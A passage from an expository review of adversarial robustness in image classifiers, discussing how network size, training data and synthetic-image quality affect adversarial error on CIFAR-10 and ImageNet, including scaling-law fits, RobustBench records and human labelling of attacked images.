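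More and colleagues used this gap to derive lower bounds on L. Their general bound grows as n^(1/d), like that of Wu, Huang and Zhang. A finer version for functions with low adversarial loss also depends on the radius. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, which appears only under a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Nobody has yet used the law to derive a minimum network size for low adversarial error on new inputs.

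### When more parameters or a closer fit do harm

The law gives a necessary condition for robustness, so a model can have more than nd parameters and still be fragile. Peter summarises an example by Bombari and colleagues (2023), who studied two kinds of simplified network. The first, a random features model, has a random, fixed first layer and trains only the output weights. It stayed fragile at every size by their measure of sensitivity. The second approximates a network by its behaviour near its initial weights. It became robust once its number of parameters, p, reached order nd, provided that its activation was symmetric around zero.

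More parameters can make adversarial error worse. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022), Hassani and Javanmard calculated the errors of adversarially trained random features models. With no attack, the lowest error occurs in models with more parameters than training examples. Under stronger attacks, such models no longer reach the lowest adversarial error, according to Peng and Yang's summary in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026).

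Peng and Yang studied the harm from fitting noisy labels closely, regardless of the model. They consider estimating a smooth function from n noisy measurements in a d-dimensional cube, when an adversary can move each input by a distance of up to ε. Error is the squared difference between the estimate at the altered input and the true function at the original one. Without an adversary, fitting every measurement exactly need not hurt, because an estimate can follow the true function almost everywhere and jump to the noisy value only at the training points. But an adversary can move any input within ε of a training point onto that point. The share of such inputs is of order nε^d, and when nε^d is small, exact fitting adds an error of the same order. When it is not small, the adversarial error does not shrink to zero.

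If 100 training inputs fall at random on a line of length 1 and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.001, the adversary can move about 18% of new inputs onto a training point. With 1,000 training inputs, the share is about 86%, so more data makes a model that fits every label exactly less robust. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size and saw it in simulations. When they increased the number of training examples from 80 to 300, adversarial error fell from 0.191 to 0.121 for a standard smoothing method but rose from 1.233 to 2.246 for a method that fits every label exactly.

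They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the standard error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the adversarial error at a radius of 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. With seven features instead of two, the adversarial error rose less relative to the standard error. The theory predicts this difference, since the harm becomes severe at a radius of about n^(−1/d), which is 0.06 for two features and 0.44 for seven.

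Peng and Yang conclude that networks that fit noisy data almost exactly cannot be optimally robust. For photographs, the unavoidable loss of robustness is probably tiny. If CIFAR-10 images filled a 28-dimensional cube, the critical radius would be about 0.68 of the cube's side, and an adversary with a small radius would almost never reach a training image from a new one. Trained networks may still lose much more robustness than the minimum, since their mistakes can extend beyond the immediate surroundings of mislabelled images.

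These results are compatible with the law, which applies only to models that fit the noise. Among those models, only a large one can be smooth. Peng and Yang instead compare models that fit the noise with models that do not. A constant function has one parameter and a Lipschitz constant of zero, which is consistent with the law because the function does not fit the noise. With coin-flip labels, the constant 0 even has the lowest possible adversarial squared error on new inputs. Adding parameters makes smooth fits possible, but it also adds steep ones, and the random features models show that training does not necessarily produce a smooth one.

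Smoothness also does not remove the damage from fitting a wrong label. A steep function can return to the correct value close to the mislabelled point, but an adversary can push nearby inputs into the small region where it is wrong. A smooth function returns gradually, so it is wrong over a wider region even without an adversary. Either region can contain a large share of new inputs in a few dimensions, though both may contain almost none in many dimensions.

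## Network size, data and adversarial error on CIFAR-10

For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, the theorems allow robust classifiers with anywhere from a few million to many billions of parameters. Experiments show how network size affects adversarial error in practice. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks below make l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 to each image.

### The first capacity experiments

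In 2017, Mądry and colleagues began with MNIST and a convolutional network with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. They repeatedly doubled the network's size and trained each version separately on unaltered images, on images altered by a one-step attack, and on images altered by projected gradient descent, with a radius of 0.3. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent, the stronger attack, gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

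Part of this need for size may come from training. In their robust MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer did anything, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter compares a pixel's brightness with a threshold, much like the rounding in Nakkiran's voting task. A far smaller first layer could do the same, though the later layers may need more capacity. When these features were copied by hand into a network without adversarial training, a simple attack fooled it on every test image.

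"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compares two networks on CIFAR-10: a residual network and a version with layers ten times wider, and so roughly 100 times as many weights.

| Network | Training | Standard error | Error under one-step attack | Error under 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 7.3% | 72.5% | 99.2% |
| Narrow | One-step | 12.6% | 9.1% | 100% |
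| Narrow | Multi-step | 20.6% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 4.8% | 67.3% | 96.5% |
| Wide | One-step | 9.7% | 4.9% | 100% |
| Wide | Multi-step | 12.7% | 43.9% | 54.2% |

One-step training gave no protection against the 20-step attack. Networks trained this way even made fewer mistakes on one-step adversarial images than on unaltered ones, because the one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that a network can learn to recognise them.

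With multi-step training, the wide network had 7.9 points less standard error than the narrow one but only 2.1 points less adversarial error, so its boundary error was higher (41.5% compared with 35.7%). The extra width mainly helped the network classify more images correctly, but many of those images were still easy to attack. The extra width also reduced the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training from 13.3 points to 7.9, as one would expect if limited capacity caused part of that loss.

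### Width, depth and extra images

Later researchers disputed whether widening networks was the right way to add capacity. Wu and colleagues raised the question in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, and Huang and colleagues modified the architecture in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. Both groups have networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published classifiers with AutoAttack and also records any stronger result from other attacks. RobustBench labels wide residual networks by depth and then width, so WideResNet-34-15 has 34 layers and is 15 times as wide as the basic design.

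Wu and colleagues' WideResNet-34-15 has an adversarial error of 39.4%, and Huang and colleagues' modified 34-layer network has 38.4%. Their training methods differ, so the one-point gap is weak evidence about the architectures. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) isolates the effect of depth better by comparing two networks of the same width trained on a million synthetic images. Going from 70 to 106 layers lowered the adversarial error only from 35.8% to 35.4%.

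Larger networks seem to help more when there are more training images. In *LAS-AT*, which uses no extra images, a network about six times larger had 1.3 points less adversarial error. In *Fixing Data Augmentation*, which does, a network about seven times larger had 3.5 points less. The quality of the images matters too. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images from a newer generator had 32.7% adversarial error, compared with 36.6% for an earlier WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million, though other details of training also differed.

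The following RobustBench entries show how far both errors have fallen.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Standard error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 12.9% | 56.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 10.3% | 40.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | External images | 8.9% | 34.1% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 6.8% | 29.3% |
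| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 6.3% | 26.3% |

The leaderboard does not count synthetic images as external data, because the generators that make them can learn from the CIFAR-10 training set. If a generator was trained on only those 50,000 photographs, its images add no information about the classes. The improvement since 2020 therefore suggests that earlier networks did not extract all the information in the original photographs.

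### A formula for size, data and data quality

The 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. They wanted to know whether networks were still fragile only because nobody had trained them at a large enough scale. They adversarially trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Training used almost every image only once, so the networks had little opportunity to memorise any.

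Seven versions of the image generators supplied data of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is 0 when those statistics match perfectly. The generators' FIDs ranged from 35.5 (the worst) to 1.65.

Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss on test images. With p parameters, n training images and an FID of q, it is

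loss = 6.69/p^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + q)^(−0.28)/n^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + q)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. Lower-quality images raise this floor and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

This is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on unaltered and altered images. To convert it, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line, which gives

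adversarial error ≈ 0.75 · loss − 0.26.

Here the error is the one under 40 steps of projected gradient descent, usually about a point lower than under AutoAttack.

At an FID of 1.65, doubling the training set from 100 million to 200 million images lowers the predicted adversarial error by about 1.2 points. Prach and Lampert gained about five points of certified accuracy per doubling, but they used at most 50,000 photographs. Increasing the network from 6 million to 316 million parameters lowers the predicted error by about 7 points. The part of the predicted error that depends on network size falls smoothly, with no jump near the 154 million parameters that the law of robustness gives for a Lipschitz constant of 1.

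The formula probably understates the disadvantage of small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs that trained networks of under 100 million parameters on more than 10 million high-quality images, because small networks did worse in those runs than the formula predicts. This is direct evidence of a shortage of capacity, since a very small network trains without trouble but cannot make full use of so many images.

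### How to divide a computing budget

The amount of computation is roughly proportional to p × n, so a larger network leaves room for fewer images. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, mostly because of the ten-step attack on every image. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when

0.24 × (size term) = 0.23 × (data term),

which makes the two terms almost equal. A hundred times more computation should then go towards a network about 9 times larger and about 11 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit based on the best runs at each budget favours size much more, with a network about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as many images.

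By this rule, the 2023 record network was too large for its data. It had 267 million parameters and 50 million synthetic images, for which the formula gives a size term of about 0.06 and a data term of about 0.13. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with only 79 million parameters on more images. Its adversarial error was 28.4%, compared with 29.3% for the larger network. They estimate that halving the size of an optimally sized network takes only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, provided the training set grows to compensate.

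Their largest network has 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different synthetic images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Its standard error is 6.3% and its adversarial error is 26.3%, so its boundary error is 20.0%. Bunzel reports that ordinary classifiers have reached a standard error of 0.5%.

### The predicted limit

With perfect synthetic images and unlimited size and data, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which corresponds to an adversarial error of about 10%. At the FID of the best generator, the floor is about 0.56 and the limit about 16%. Bartoldson and colleagues designed a second formula to cover even the worst images. Its floor at an FID of 0 is 0.52, which converts in the same way to 13%, so the limit depends noticeably on the choice of formula.

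Adversarial error approaches the limit slowly as computation grows. If image quality stayed the same, using a hundred times the record network's computation would lower the predicted error only from 26% to about 22%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their record network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. They conclude that further progress needs better training algorithms and architectures.

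### Attacked images that people also misread

An error floor above zero could come from a flaw in the formula or from some attacked images no longer matching their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their record network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the originals.

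On average, the people chose the original label for about 64% of the altered images, roughly 25 percentage points less than for the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their error rate on the whole attacked test set would be 9.5%, close to the predicted limit of 10%.

The team also counted how many altered images no longer matched their labels. They considered an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

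Without the invalid images, the record network's adversarial error drops from 26.3% to 20.5% and the estimated human error from 9.5% to 3.5%. The benchmark therefore somewhat overstates networks' adversarial error, but people can recognise the object in most of the images that fool the record network.

The close match between 9.5% and 10% may be partly a coincidence. The raters seem to have mislabelled about 11% of the original images in this difficult selection, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points and is unrelated to the attack. The altered images were designed to fool one particular network, so they do not measure how well people would classify images designed to fool people. The share of invalid images may also change as networks improve, since earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary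 ones. The sample was also small, with only three raters, all from the same research group.

Even so, the study casts doubt on the common assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters an image's true class. Yang and colleagues measured wide gaps between CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes, but these gaps do not guarantee that the assumption holds, because an attack can create an image that people assign to another class even though it is far from every existing photograph of that class.

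The weaker ten-step attack used in training can also change what an image appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues give the example of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the attack. Adversarial training still labels such an image "horse", so some of its labels are in effect wrong.

### The record in 2026

The network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds an operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. It seemed to lower this network's adversarial error to 24.7%, but an attack adapted to the added operation raised the figure to 26.9%, slightly worse than the original network. Bunzel (July 2026) still gives the earlier figure of 24.7%.

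The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and with one on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the adversarial error of the RobustBench entry for MeanSparse rose from 55.2% to 57.8% on re-testing, compared with 57.3% for the network it modifies. In all three cases, MeanSparse had mainly made the network harder to attack with the standard tools.

Some entries have slightly higher adversarial error in exchange for lower standard error. For example, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has a standard error of 4.8% and an adversarial error of 30.3%.

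The scaling formula has held up in every test so far. The record network was larger and saw more images than any in the fit. For this network, the rounded constants predict an adversarial error of about 26% under projected gradient descent, or about 27% under AutoAttack. The measured error was 26.3%, and the real photographs in the network's training data may explain why it did slightly better than the AutoAttack prediction. The record has stood for two years, which is consistent with the slow progress the formula predicts but may also mean that few groups have used as much computation on the problem. No network has come close enough to the predicted limit to test it.

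Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that removing the hardest images from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improves adversarial accuracy by more than removing them from ordinary training improves standard accuracy. An adversarially trained network eventually fits these images by memorising them, and its adversarial error on test images starts to rise just when it begins to fit the 10,000 hardest. More data therefore helps only if the network can learn something general from it. Lee and colleagues propose keeping the hard images but giving them softer labels, which train the network to be less confident about them.

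Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, asked how many parameters have to change to make a network robust. They took ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10. 5% of its parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Updating only 3.6% of the parameters gave lower adversarial error than updating all of them, under each of four attacks.

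This does not mean that a network with 3.6% of the parameters would be enough. Setting the 5% of parameters with the largest gradients to zero raised the adversarial error from 56.4% to 96.3%, but setting a random 10% to zero also raised it, to 67.8%. The network still relies on parameters that adversarial training need not change. Its adversarial error was about as high as that of Mądry and colleagues' wide network, so the experiment provides little evidence about the capacity needed to match the record.

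### ImageNet and much larger training sets

Attacks on robust ImageNet classifiers usually have a radius of only 4/255, but the classifiers have to separate 1,000 classes. The 30 robust networks that Bunzel compared average 26.9% standard error and 53.3% adversarial error. The ten most robust average 22.1% standard error, compared with 9.0% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture and training data. The 30 robust networks average 8.5 points more standard error than ordinary networks with the same architecture.

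Earlier work cited in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that larger networks also tend to be more robust on ImageNet under AutoAttack. But Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula only to wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and leave open whether network size and data should grow at similar rates for transformers on ImageNet.

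Zimmerli and colleagues studied a much wider range of scale, using 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an alteration. On average, this share was 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models are usually trained on more data, so the researchers also fitted both factors together. The effect of data then fell to 0.5 points, while the effect of size was still 12.5 points.

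These figures describe how well large models cope with visible distortions, and adversarial error need not follow the same pattern, as Ford and colleagues' contrast test showed. They therefore need not conflict with the results on CIFAR-10, even though they make size appear far more important than data. The alterations were random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric masks, inserted objects, common image corruptions and changes of artistic style. None of the attacks used a model's gradients or searched for the worst change within a fixed radius. The models also differed in architecture, training method and data quality, and some trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more.
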